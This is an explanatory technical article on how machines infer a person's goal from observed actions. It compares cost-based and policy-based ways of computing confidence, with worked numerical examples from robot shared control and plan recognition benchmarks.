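# Measuring confidence in a person's inferred goal from the probability of their actions

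## What does it mean to be confident about another person's goal?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what a person or other agent is trying to achieve from their actions. A robot arm has to do this to help someone pick up objects, and a vehicle has to do it to anticipate where a pedestrian will cross. In the usual formulation, which *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) states formally, the observer has a finite list of candidate goals and a sequence of actions, and either ranks the goals or assigns each a probability.

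An assistive machine that infers a person wants the cup also needs a measure of how far to trust that inference, because if it pulls towards the wrong object, the person has to fight it. Confidence is that degree of trust, expressed as a number. Two families of methods produce such numbers. Cost-based models describe each goal by a cost, and compare the cost of what the person did with the cost of good plans for that goal. Policy-based models describe each goal by a rule that gives every possible action a probability, and calculate how probable the person's actual actions were under that rule.

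### States, actions, costs and policies

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, for instance the position of the arm and of the objects on the table. An *action* is what the person does in that state, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions. The *goal* is what the person is trying to bring about. (Many robotics papers call it the "intent".)

A *cost* is a number that measures how badly behaviour serves a given goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) assigns costs to the movements of agents walking through a maze. A step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. The best plan for a goal is then the route to it with the lowest total cost.

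A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Each goal has its own policy, since someone who wants the cup moves differently from someone who wants the bowl.

Suppose a person steers a robot arm with three inputs: left, straight and right. A cup stands ahead to the left and a bowl ahead to the right. The machine knows these two goals, and has one policy for each:

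| Input | Probability if the goal is the cup | Probability if the goal is the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| straight | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The table is the same in every state, which simplifies the arithmetic. A realistic policy would vary with the state, because an arm that has overshot the cup should turn back.

### Bayes' rule for goals

The *prior* P(g) is the probability of goal g before the person has done anything. It is one half each for the cup and the bowl, but priors can differ between goals. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) made the prior inversely proportional to the length of the shortest plan, so nearby goals have higher priors.

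The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions if g were the true goal. When each action depends only on the current state and on a goal that stays fixed, the likelihood is a product of the policy's probabilities, one for each action:

P(a₁, …, aₜ | g) = π(a₁|s₁, g) × … × π(aₜ|sₜ, g)

The *posterior* is the probability of each goal after the actions are in. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and then divides by the total over all known goals, so that the results sum to one:

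P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) = P(g) P(a₁, …, aₜ | g) / Σ P(g′) P(a₁, …, aₜ | g′)

For a few short sequences the rule gives the following.

| Inputs so far | Likelihood, cup | Likelihood, bowl | Posterior, cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| left, straight | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| left, right | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| left, left | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

An action changes the posterior only through the ratio of the probabilities the two policies give it. Each "left" multiplies the odds for the cup by six, and each "right" divides them by six. "Straight" leaves the odds unchanged because both policies give it a probability of 0.3.

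A posterior that stays at one half can therefore be correct. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, give the example of a pedestrian partway across an intersection whose path and heading still suit two of four exits. They argue that an observer who settles on one exit at that point is wrong, even if the pedestrian later takes it, because the evidence did not yet support that choice.

### The Boltzmann model

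Policies have to come from somewhere. A machine can learn them from recordings of people, or it can derive them from costs, and for the derivation most of the literature uses the Boltzmann model. The assumption is that people tend to choose cheap options but do not always manage it: the cheaper an option is for the goal, the more probable it is, and no option of finite cost is impossible. In symbols, with C(x) the cost of option x for goal g,

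P(x | g) = exp(−β C(x)) / Σ exp(−β C(x′))

where the sum runs over all the options the person had. The options may be whole trajectories or single actions. For a single action, the relevant cost is that of taking the action and then reaching the goal as cheaply as possible.

The number β, or inverse temperature, sets how strongly choices favour low cost. Suppose that, for someone who wants the cup, going straight costs 0.69 units more than going left, and going right costs 1.79 more. With β = 1, the formula gives left, straight and right probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the cup policy above. With β = 2, it gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which is the policy of a more exact operator. With β = 0, every input has probability one third, and the goal makes no difference to the person's behaviour.

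The choice of β also determines how quickly a machine becomes confident. If both policies have β = 2, a single "left" raises the posterior for the cup to 0.97, which takes two lefts when β = 1. The difference comes from the assumption about how careful people are, not from any change in the person's behaviour.

### Which goal is best, and does any goal fit?

The question of how confident the machine is in the cup can mean two things. One is how much more probable the cup is than the other known goals. The posterior measures this *relative confidence*, and two numbers summarize the posterior. The margin is the gap in probability between the best goal and the runner-up. The entropy is highest when all goals are equally probable and zero when one goal has all the probability. After one "left", the margin is 0.71, and the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.6.

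The other question is whether the cup explains the person's behaviour well, regardless of the alternatives. This is *absolute fit*. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods that track uncertainty over a person's objective assess which hypothesis might be correct, but not whether any of them is. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance to the table. Every objective on the list then explains the push badly, so ranking them is of little use.

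The two quantities can differ greatly even in the small example. Suppose the person actually wants a plate straight ahead, which is not among the machine's known goals, and gives ten inputs: two lefts and eight straights. The cup and bowl policies give "straight" the same probability, so the eight straights cancel out and only the two lefts affect the posterior, which is 0.97 for the cup. Yet a person following either policy would produce eight or more straights in ten inputs only about once in 630 attempts. The posterior doesn't reflect this because dividing by the total over known goals removes all information about how unusual the whole sequence was.

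*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a simulated robot arm followed an ideal path to a goal missing from the robot's list. The posterior for one of the known goals quickly went to 1, and a rule that gave the robot control in proportion to that posterior would have left the user with none. The paper's own confidence measure, which tracks how well the path fits a known goal, stayed low enough to leave the user in full control. The test used only one path in a simulator, but the same problem can occur with any robot because the probabilities of the listed goals must sum to 1 even when none of them is right.

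Fit can also be high while relative confidence is low, as when the pedestrian at the intersection walks a path that suits two exits very well.

The likelihood, before Bayes' rule normalizes it, needs some correction to measure fit because it shrinks with every action. Ten lefts in a row, the sequence that the cup policy makes most probable, still have a likelihood of only 0.006. A usable measure has to compare the likelihood with something, such as the likelihood that the policy would typically produce over the same number of actions. Even then, the result can be wrong. Bobu and colleagues concede that a person may want something outside the robot's list while their input still looks close to one of the listed objectives, in which case the robot will mistake a missing goal for slight noise.

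Much of the field avoids the issue by assuming a *closed goal set*, meaning that the true goal is among the candidates. *GRAIL* (2026), which learns a policy for each goal from demonstrations, lists this assumption among its limitations and describes it as the standard formulation. The assumption is reasonable when the designer controls the scene but less so in a kitchen, and some recent systems drop it. In a study described in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), twelve people shared control of a robot arm that had no advance list of tasks and had to propose candidate goals itself.

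### Where the question comes from

Three lines of research arrived at the same mathematics. One was in cognitive science, where the aim was to explain how people infer one another's goals. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that an observer uses a model of how a rational agent acts on a goal to infer the goal from the actions, which is called inverse planning. Their 2009 study tested this on sixteen participants, who watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals and rated, at pauses, how likely each goal was. A model in which the agent occasionally changes its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal.

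Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since a crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96. Stronger evidence comes from trials in which the latest moves suited two goals equally but the earlier route favoured one of them, because the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it. People rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, so they were using the whole path.

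In that study, the fixed-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5, while the richer models did so at 2 or above, even though the dots on the screen were the same. The fixed-goal model could explain a change of direction only as noise, so it matched people best when it assumed a noisier agent, which means a lower β. A low β may therefore reflect a model with too few explanations for behavior rather than a careless person.

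In artificial intelligence the corresponding problem is plan recognition, which Ramírez and Geffner describe as planning in reverse. Their 2009 method kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), they gave an example in which an agent crosses a grid to one of six goals by a slightly wasteful route, and this test rules out all six. They replaced the test with a posterior over the goals. For each goal, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not, and a Boltzmann model turns the cost difference into a likelihood. The new method tolerates wasteful routes, but it cannot rule out all six goals as the strict test could, because their posterior probabilities always sum to one.

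Robotics researchers came to the question through shared control, in which a person and a machine steer together. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) trace the idea to manipulators for radioactive material that Goertz proposed in 1963, which could turn a crank from an operator's imprecise inputs. They treat assistance as a blend of the user's input and the robot's prediction, and propose that the robot's confidence should determine the proportions. They suggest several measures of confidence. One is closeness to the predicted goal, which ignores how the arm got there and can mislead when the arm passes a cup on its way elsewhere. Another is the probability of the predicted goal, which measures relative confidence. They add that, where a cost function is available, confidence should also depend on how well the user's input matches it, which measures absolute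 fit. After a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the blend should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) measured fit by reinterpreting β in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They had a small quadcopter fly around a walking person and predict the person's steps with a Boltzmann policy. The robot kept a probability for each of about ten values of β, rather than treating β as a fixed trait of the person, and updated these probabilities after every step according to how probable each value made that step. When the person swerves to avoid a coffee spill that isn't in the robot's model, low values of β become more probable and the predictions spread out. For this reason, Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence".

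Zurek and colleagues applied the idea to shared control, using costs to estimate a separate β for each known goal. Near the end of their method, they remark that if goals were represented as policies instead, one could derive a similar confidence measure from the probabilities of the person's actions under a stochastic policy, but they do not derive it. The 2018 quadcopter system comes close because it already updates β from action probabilities, but its policy is built from a cost and includes β as an adjustable parameter. A policy learned from recordings may have neither a cost nor an adjustable β. It gives action probabilities, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Zurek and colleagues do not specify what a machine should compute from them.

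## How is confidence computed when a goal is a cost?

A cost-based model scores a goal by how much a person's actions would have wasted if that goal were the true one. Ramírez and Geffner compute each goal's likelihood from the difference between the costs of two plans, and Zurek and colleagues estimate β from a nearly identical difference.

### The cost of complying with the observations

Ramírez and Geffner work with classical planning problems, in which the effect of every action is certain and the observer knows the starting state. The observations O are a list of actions in order, possibly with some missing. A plan complies with O if it contains those actions in that order, even if it also contains others.

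For each goal G, the planner's two runs give c(G, O), the lowest cost of a plan that complies with the observations, and c(G, ¬O), the lowest cost of a plan that does not. An ordinary planner can do both runs because the method writes the observations into the planning problem. Each observed action gets an extra effect, a marker that becomes true only if the previous observed action's marker is already true. A plan complies exactly when it makes the last marker true, so the first run's goal is "reach G with the last marker true" and the second's is "reach G with the last marker false".

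The quantity of interest is the difference:

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

The Boltzmann model gives complying a weight of exp(−β c(G, O)) and not complying a weight of exp(−β c(G, ¬O)). An agent must do one or the other, so dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives the likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If complying adds no cost, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. The likelihood falls towards zero as complying adds more cost. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

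In Ramírez and Geffner's grid example, "Noisy Walk", an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. After six steps, the minimum cost of a route to goal A is 7 + 3√2 (about 11.24) if the route includes those steps and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.07) if it does not. The difference, Δ, is about 3.17. For goal C, Δ is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83.

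| Goal | Δ after step 6 | Likelihood if β = 1 | Likelihood if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.17 | 0.040 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.304 | 0.160 |

With equal priors, C is therefore about 7.6 times as probable as A if β is 1, and about 91 times as probable if β is 2. The agent is actually heading for E. Goals A, B and C lead until step 3, C and D lead after step 7, and E leads alone only after step 11.

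Ramírez and Geffner compare the cost of complying with the observed actions to the cost of not complying, rather than to the cost of the best plan overall, which may seem the more obvious comparison. They defend this choice with another grid, where the agent can move only horizontally or vertically and three goals lie above it: one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. The agent first moves up, which fits a lowest-cost plan for all three goals. Avoiding that move would add two steps to the route to the middle goal, but the agent could reach either outer goal at the same cost by first moving sideways. Δ is therefore −2 for the middle goal and 0 for the others, and with β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.5. The middle goal ranks higher because it makes the upward move more predictable.

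This refinement rarely matters. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proves that subtracting the cost of the cheapest plan gives the same number unless every cheapest plan contains the observations, as with the middle goal. This simpler difference, called the *excess cost*, is the cost of the observed behaviour plus the best completion, minus the cost of the best plan from the start. In Noisy Walk, the first six steps are wasteful for both A and C, so the values of Δ above are also excess costs. The simpler version needs about half as many planner runs, since the cost of the best plan from the start does not change as observations arrive. In route-finding, the goals can even be ranked without using the path so far.

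The simpler version loses some information about fit. Excess cost is never negative, so the likelihood never exceeds one half. An agent following the only good route to a goal also gets the same score as one following any of a thousand equally good routes.

### What the tests over six domains measured

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem, including spelling words with blocks, delivering packages and attacking computer servers. They took a plan for a hidden goal, revealed between 10% and 100% of its actions, and checked whether the method ranked that goal as the most probable, alone or tied. The table shows the share of problems in which it did, for a planner that guarantees the lowest-cost plan and for a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds.

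| Domain | Average number of goals | Optimal planner, 10% seen | Optimal planner, 50% seen | Greedy planner, 10% seen | Greedy planner, 50% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Intrusion detection | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistics | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Campus | 2 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

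With exact costs, the hidden goal was always among the top-ranked goals once half of the actions were visible. The perfect score for block words with 10% of the actions visible is less impressive than it looks, because on average six of the twenty words tied for first place.

The greedy planner uses the first plan it finds, which may have a far higher cost than the lowest-cost plan. The difference can vary between goals, so Δ can rank the goals wrongly. On block words with a tenth of the actions visible, the greedy planner never ranked the hidden word first. With half of the actions visible, it took an average of 53 seconds per block-words problem, compared with 1,423 for the optimal planner. A third planner, which kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds per problem, almost matched the optimal one.

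These tests measure how well the method ranks goals, not whether a goal with a posterior of 0.8 is correct 80% of the time. Planners also generated the hidden plans, which were optimal in four of the domains, so the observed agents behaved much as the method assumes.

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that this has distorted results across the field, because nearly all later methods use the same test problems or derived ones. They generated five different plans for each goal and ran a leading recogniser that looks for landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must bring about. With a tenth of the actions visible, its precision (the share of the goals it selected that were correct) was 57% when they required success on at least one of the five plans, and 13% when they required success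 on all five. With every action visible, the figures were 95% and 93%. This recogniser does not use cost differences, so the result doesn't show that Ramírez and Geffner's method would do as badly, but it is a reason to distrust high scores on a few early actions when each goal is tested with only one plan.

### From excess cost to an estimate of β

Ramírez and Geffner fix β in advance. Zurek and colleagues instead choose, for each goal, the value of β that makes the person's behaviour most probable. This value is high if the path is efficient for that goal and low if the path makes little sense for it.

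Their starting point is the Boltzmann model, with whole trajectories of the robot arm as the options. After t steps the machine has seen only part of a trajectory, so it has to allow for all the ways the person might continue. If costs add up along the way, the probability of the part seen so far is

exp(−β × cost so far) × Z(now) / Z(start)

Here Z(now) is the integral of exp(−β × cost) over all continuations from the current state, and Z(start) is the same integral over all trajectories from the beginning.

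An arm with seven joints has far too many trajectories for a computer to evaluate these integrals exactly. Zurek and colleagues use Laplace's method, which Dragan and Srinivasa had worked out for predicting the goals of people operating robots. The idea is that most of the integral comes from trajectories close to the cheapest one. Near that trajectory the cost looks like the bottom of a bowl: its slope is zero, and it rises with the square of the deviation. The integral then becomes that of a bell curve, which has an exact solution:

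Z ≈ exp(−β C*) × (2π/β)^(n/2) / √|H|

C* is the lowest cost of any trajectory. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, which describes how steeply the cost rises away from that minimum. n is the number of values the person can still choose. With k action dimensions and an episode of T steps, n is Tk at the start and (T − t)k after t steps.

When Z(now) is divided by Z(start), most of the factors containing β cancel, and the likelihood becomes

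P(trajectory so far | β) ≈ exp(−βE) × (β/2π)^(tk/2) × a factor that does not depend on β

where E is the excess cost. Raising β makes wasteful paths less probable, through the first factor, but it also concentrates probability around the good paths, through the second. To find the best compromise, take the logarithm, which is −βE + (tk/2) ln β plus a constant, and set its derivative with respect to β to zero:

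−E + tk/(2β) = 0, so β̂ = tk / (2E)

The estimate β̂ is inversely proportional to the excess cost per step, which makes it usable over time. If someone keeps steering with the same small imprecision, their total excess cost grows, but their β̂ stays roughly the same. The likelihood in Ramírez and Geffner's method has no such correction for length.

Suppose the person steering towards the cup or the bowl moves the arm in two dimensions, and the robot has observed ten steps, so k = 2 and t = 10. If the path's excess cost is 2 for the cup and 20 for the bowl, then β̂ is 20/4 = 5 for the cup and 20/40 = 0.5 for the bowl. Each goal's β̂ is computed independently of the other goals, so removing the bowl from the list would leave the cup's at 5. If β̂ is below a chosen threshold for every known goal, the robot infers that the person has a different goal.

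The estimate is fairly rough. If the bowl-shaped approximation were exact, a person with a true β of 5 would have a total excess cost of 2 on average after these ten steps, typically varying by about a third from one attempt to the next. After a single step, the excess cost would typically vary by as much as its own average. So after ten steps, chance could easily explain a difference between a β̂ of 5 and one of 4, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between 5 and 0.5.

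Zurek and colleagues also use β̂ to choose the most probable goal, by putting each goal's own estimate into its likelihood. The term exp(−β̂E) then equals exp(−tk/2) for every goal, so if the matrices H are similar, the odds between two goals depend only on the ratio of their estimates, raised to the power tk/2. For the cup and the bowl, the odds are (5/0.5)^10, or ten billion to one. Because the odds become this extreme after only ten steps, β̂ has to serve as the measure of fit.

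One awkward feature of the formula is that a perfectly efficient path has an excess cost of zero and hence an infinite β̂, even after one step. In practice, Zurek and colleagues therefore add an exponential prior, which treats high values of β as less probable in advance. The prior multiplies the likelihood by exp(−λβ), where λ is a positive number the designer chooses, and the estimate becomes

β̂ = tk / (2(λ + E))

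With λ = 1, the estimates in the example fall from 5 to 3.3 for the cup and from 0.5 to 0.48 for the bowl. A perfect path now gets a β̂ of 1 after one step and 10 after ten steps, so confidence builds up as evidence arrives.

### The units of β̂

Suppose the cost of a path is the sum of the arm's distances to the goal, measured in centimetres at each step. If a programmer switches to millimetres, every cost becomes ten times as large. The excess cost for the cup rises from 2 to 20, and β̂ falls from 5 to 0.5, although the person has done the same thing. Zurek and colleagues' system leaves the person in full control whenever β̂ is 1 or less, so the change of units alone would switch the assistance off.

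A fixed threshold on β̂ is therefore valid for only one scale of costs, and λ has to change with that scale too. Multiplying all costs by the same number at least preserves the order of the goals. The problem is worse when one goal's cost is a hand-written distance and another's is a neural network trained on demonstrations. The formula doesn't put the two on the same scale, so the goal with the numerically smaller costs tends to get the higher β̂.

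Bobu and colleagues write that the absolute value of β "does not have a universal meaning". In their model, a cost is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance from a cup to the table, and doubling all the weights while halving β changes none of the predictions. They therefore require the weights to have a fixed overall length, so that β can be compared across objectives. The feature values still depend on the units in which they are measured.

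For physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm to change its path, their estimate has the same form as the one above, with the excess effort of the push in place of the excess cost of a path. A push straight towards the table is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to it and gets a high β̂, whereas a mostly sideways push with the same result gets a low one. They also collected pushes from people whom they had told what to aim for, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. They used these examples to learn how β̂ is distributed for explainable and unexplainable pushes, then used the two distributions to convert a new β̂ into a probability that the push is explainable. A change of units would shift the distributions together with the estimate, provided that someone recomputed them. The method needs a set of labelled examples for each feature.

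Another option is to divide the two costs instead of subtracting them. Masters and Sardina describe recognisers by Vered and Kaminka that use this ratio, which has no units. For goal A in Noisy Walk it is 8.07/11.24, or about 0.72, whether distances are measured in centimetres or miles. But the same two-metre detour then counts for less on a long journey than on a short one, and it isn't obvious that it should. More recently, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses the same pair of plans to compute a bounded score, which is 1 if the observations fit a lowest-cost plan for the goal and falls the more they depart from one.

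### What the designer has to supply

Both methods need a cost function for every goal. For reaching an object, the distance to it may be enough, and Dragan and Srinivasa argue that even simple guesses can be useful for prediction. Pouring from a cup has no obvious formula, and Zurek and colleagues learn its cost from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a cost that makes the demonstrated behaviour a good choice.

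The planner also has to find good plans. If it overestimates the cost of the best plan from the start, the excess cost is too small and β̂ is too high, so the machine becomes more confident because it planned poorly. The excess cost can even be negative, which makes β̂ meaningless. Laplace's method also assumes that trajectories near one best path can represent all the others. When Bobu and colleagues had time to compute offline, they avoided this assumption by replacing the integral with a sum over 1,500 sampled trajectories, although they concede that their way of choosing the samples has no theoretical justification.

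Finally, the planner needs a model of how the world responds to actions. In Ramírez and Geffner's version, the outcome of each action must be certain and the starting state must be known. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) notes that earlier planning-based recognisers also assume the observer cannot act to get better evidence.

*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) compares the observations with a probability distribution derived from estimated solution paths for each goal. Behaviour is rational if it is close to that distribution. This method still needs plans, but the likelihood no longer depends only on the difference between two costs.

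### Goals made of subtasks

People often describe what someone is doing at a higher level than single actions. A cook who picks up an onion and chops it is making soup, and the soup may be one course of a dinner. Planners represent this with hierarchical task networks, which break a large task such as making soup into smaller ones until only basic actions are left. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) presents the first planning-based method that infers probabilities for such goals.

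The method models the observations as the result of three steps. First, the person chooses how to break the task down, and lower-cost breakdowns are more probable under a Boltzmann model. Next, the person carries out the basic actions in some workable order. Finally, the observer sees some or all of the actions completed so far. The likelihood of a goal is approximately the probability of the best execution that contains the observations, divided by the probability of the best execution overall. Ramírez and Geffner make the same comparison using costs instead of probabilities.

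The comparison corrects a flaw in an earlier recogniser by Höller and colleagues, which looked for the lowest-cost plan containing the observations. Suppose that one goal has plans costing 4 and 6, another has a single plan costing 7, and the observations fit only the plans costing 6 and 7. The earlier recogniser picks the first goal because 6 is less than 7. But someone with that goal would have passed up the plan costing 4, for an excess cost of 2, whereas someone with the second goal would have followed their lowest-cost plan, for an excess cost of 0. The comparison therefore favours the second goal.

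Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a cooking benchmark with more than 1,000 possible meals. Running the planner for every meal would take too long, so they calculated probabilities only for the five meals with the lowest-cost plans that included the observed actions. The table compares their full model with a simpler one that uses only the excess cost, in cases where the observer sees every action up to a certain point.

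| Share of the plan seen | Top choice correct, full model | Top choice correct, excess cost only | True meal among the five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 100% |

The full model does better early, and the simple excess cost does better later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later result to the benchmark, whose plans came from planners that minimize cost, as the simpler model assumes. People may not cook that way, so the table doesn't show which model would suit them better.

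The last column matters more for confidence because the probabilities of the five candidates sum to one even when the true meal is not among them. With a fifth of the plan visible, the true meal was missing in more than three quarters of cases. The closed goal set fails here because of a shortcut in the computation, even though the designer had listed every possible meal. A machine that used these probabilities to decide whether to help would often be choosing among five wrong meals.

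In theory, the method can also handle actions unrelated to the goal, because a stray action lowers the goal's likelihood without reducing it to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested an older recogniser, by Höller and colleagues, on a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara with one stray action added. When the stray action was pouring milk into a second pot, the recogniser returned vanilla pudding as an additional goal. When it was adding spaghetti to a third pot, the recogniser returned no explanation at all. Zhang and colleagues could not run their own method on the same records because computing the likelihood requires a planner that can insert unrelated actions into a plan, and they did not have one.

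## How is confidence computed when a goal is a policy?

A policy-based model needs no planner while the person is acting. The machine looks up how probable the latest action was under each goal's policy and updates the posterior.

### The likelihood as a running sum

Suppose the machine records a series of states and actions: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. If the person's goal is g, they choose each action with probability π(a|s, g), and the world then moves to a new state s′ with some probability T(s′|s, a). The probability of the whole record, given the starting state, is

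π(a₁|s₁, g) T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × … × π(aₜ|sₜ, g) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

The goal appears in the policy factors but not in T, because pushing the stick left moves the arm the same way whether the person wants the cup or the bowl. When Bayes' rule divides one goal's likelihood by the total over all goals, the T factors cancel, leaving only the product of the policy's probabilities. The machine therefore doesn't need a model of how the world responds to actions, which a cost-based approach would require.

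The cancellation fails if the goal affects the world other than through the person's actions. If a second person knows the goal and nudges the arm, the arm's movement is also evidence of the goal. The cancellation also fails if the machine observes the arm's positions but not the person's inputs. The probability of a movement is then the sum of π(a|s, g) T(s′|s, a) over all actions that could have caused it, and T can't be factored out of that sum.

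In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

log P(a₁, …, aₜ | g) = log π(a₁|s₁, g) + … + log π(aₜ|sₜ, g)

One reason to add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities is that the product can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. A thousand actions with a probability of 0.3 each have a likelihood of about 10⁻⁵²³, which gets rounded to zero. The sum is also easy to update, since each new action adds one term. The negative of that term is the action's *surprise*, which is zero if the policy gave the action a probability of 1 and larger the less probable the action was.

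The machine can update the posterior in the same way, by multiplying each goal's current probability by π(a|s, g) for the new action and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the person steering the arm enters left, straight, left, left, the numbers change as follows, in natural logarithms.

| Input | Running sum, cup | Running sum, bowl | Posterior, cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | −0.51 | −2.30 | 0.857 |
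| straight | −1.71 | −3.51 | 0.857 |
| left | −2.23 | −5.81 | 0.973 |
| left | −2.74 | −8.11 | 0.995 |

The final likelihoods are 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0648 for the cup and 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0003 for the bowl. The odds are 216 to 1 in favor of the cup, and confidence in the cup is 0.0648/0.0651, or about 0.995.

### Policies from a planner, and actions nobody saw

A designer who has a cost for each goal can use it to compute a policy in advance. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) does this for people who don't know everything about their surroundings. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which actions have uncertain results and the agent sees only part of the state. The agent acts on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. For each goal, a planner computes the expected cost of reaching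 it from any belief, and the Boltzmann model turns these costs into action probabilities.

If the observer sees every action and everything the agent sees, the likelihood is again a product over steps. It includes the probabilities of what the agent saw, which cancel as T did because they depend on the belief and the action, not on the goal.

The likelihood of the observations is harder to compute when the observer misses some actions. Ramírez and Geffner estimate it by simulating the pursuit of each goal many times, choosing actions with the probabilities in that goal's policy. The estimate is the share of simulated executions that contain the observed actions in the right order, with any number of other actions in between.

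In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. When an item is in the drawer he opens, he overlooks it with probability 0.2. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again.

| Goal | Prior | Posterior |
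|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| both | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Someone who wanted B would have had little reason to start with drawer 1. Going back to it makes sense if he wanted A, since he may have overlooked A the first time. This reasoning would not work in a cost-based model that assumes a known starting state, because the second visit would look like wasted effort.

The posterior is still conservative, partly because of the gaps in the observations. A simulated execution counts as a match even if it contains many other actions, so a long and aimless search can match almost any sequence of observations. For actions that an observer could not have missed, Ramírez and Geffner suggest counting an execution as a match only if it contains each action exactly as often as the observer saw it. The absence of such an action then also counts as evidence.

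Simulation also gives unreliable estimates of small likelihoods. If a machine had to estimate the bowl's likelihood of 0.0003 from 10,000 simulated sequences, it would find three matches on average. About one time in twenty, it would find none and compute a posterior of exactly zero for the bowl.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method with 10,000 simulations per goal. In a kitchen with five possible dishes, the method ranked the true dish first in 73% of cases when the observer saw 30% of the actions, and in 95% when it saw 70%. For the drawers the figures were 77% and 93%, and in an office with three goals the method was always right. Each case took between 25 and 95 seconds. However, the observed agents always took the action with the lowest expected cost, and the recogniser did best with a high β, which assumes that agents almost always do this. The test therefore shows that the inference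 works when the policy is right, but it doesn't show that people follow such a policy.

A simpler way to handle a gap is to leave the missing action out of the product. If the machine misses the second of the four inputs in the running example, the likelihoods are 0.216 and 0.001, and the posterior is still 0.995. This calculation is exact only because the policies in the example are the same in every state. In general, where the person ends up after the gap is also evidence. An arm that reappears next to the cup was probably heading there, and a product over the visible actions leaves this out. Simulating whole executions can take it into account.

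### Learning the policies by trial and error

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) replaces the planner with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its system, GRAQL, uses Q-learning to build a table for each goal. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. Reaching the goal earns 100, everything else earns nothing, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Once the table is accurate, the entry for an action that begins a shortest path of n steps is therefore 100 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

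To get a policy from the table, GRAQL divides each entry by the sum of the entries for that state. Amado and colleagues call this a softmax, but a softmax, which is the Boltzmann formula, takes exponentials before dividing, and this makes a large difference. Suppose that for someone who wants the cup, left is the best input, straight wastes one step and right wastes two. The values are then in the ratio 1 : 0.9 : 0.81, and the policy gives left, straight and right probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. If the bowl's policy is the mirror image, a single "left" multiplies the odds for the cup by only 1.23, and it takes 26 lefts to reach the odds that three gave before. GRAQL's formula also has no β that a designer could adjust to sharpen the policy.

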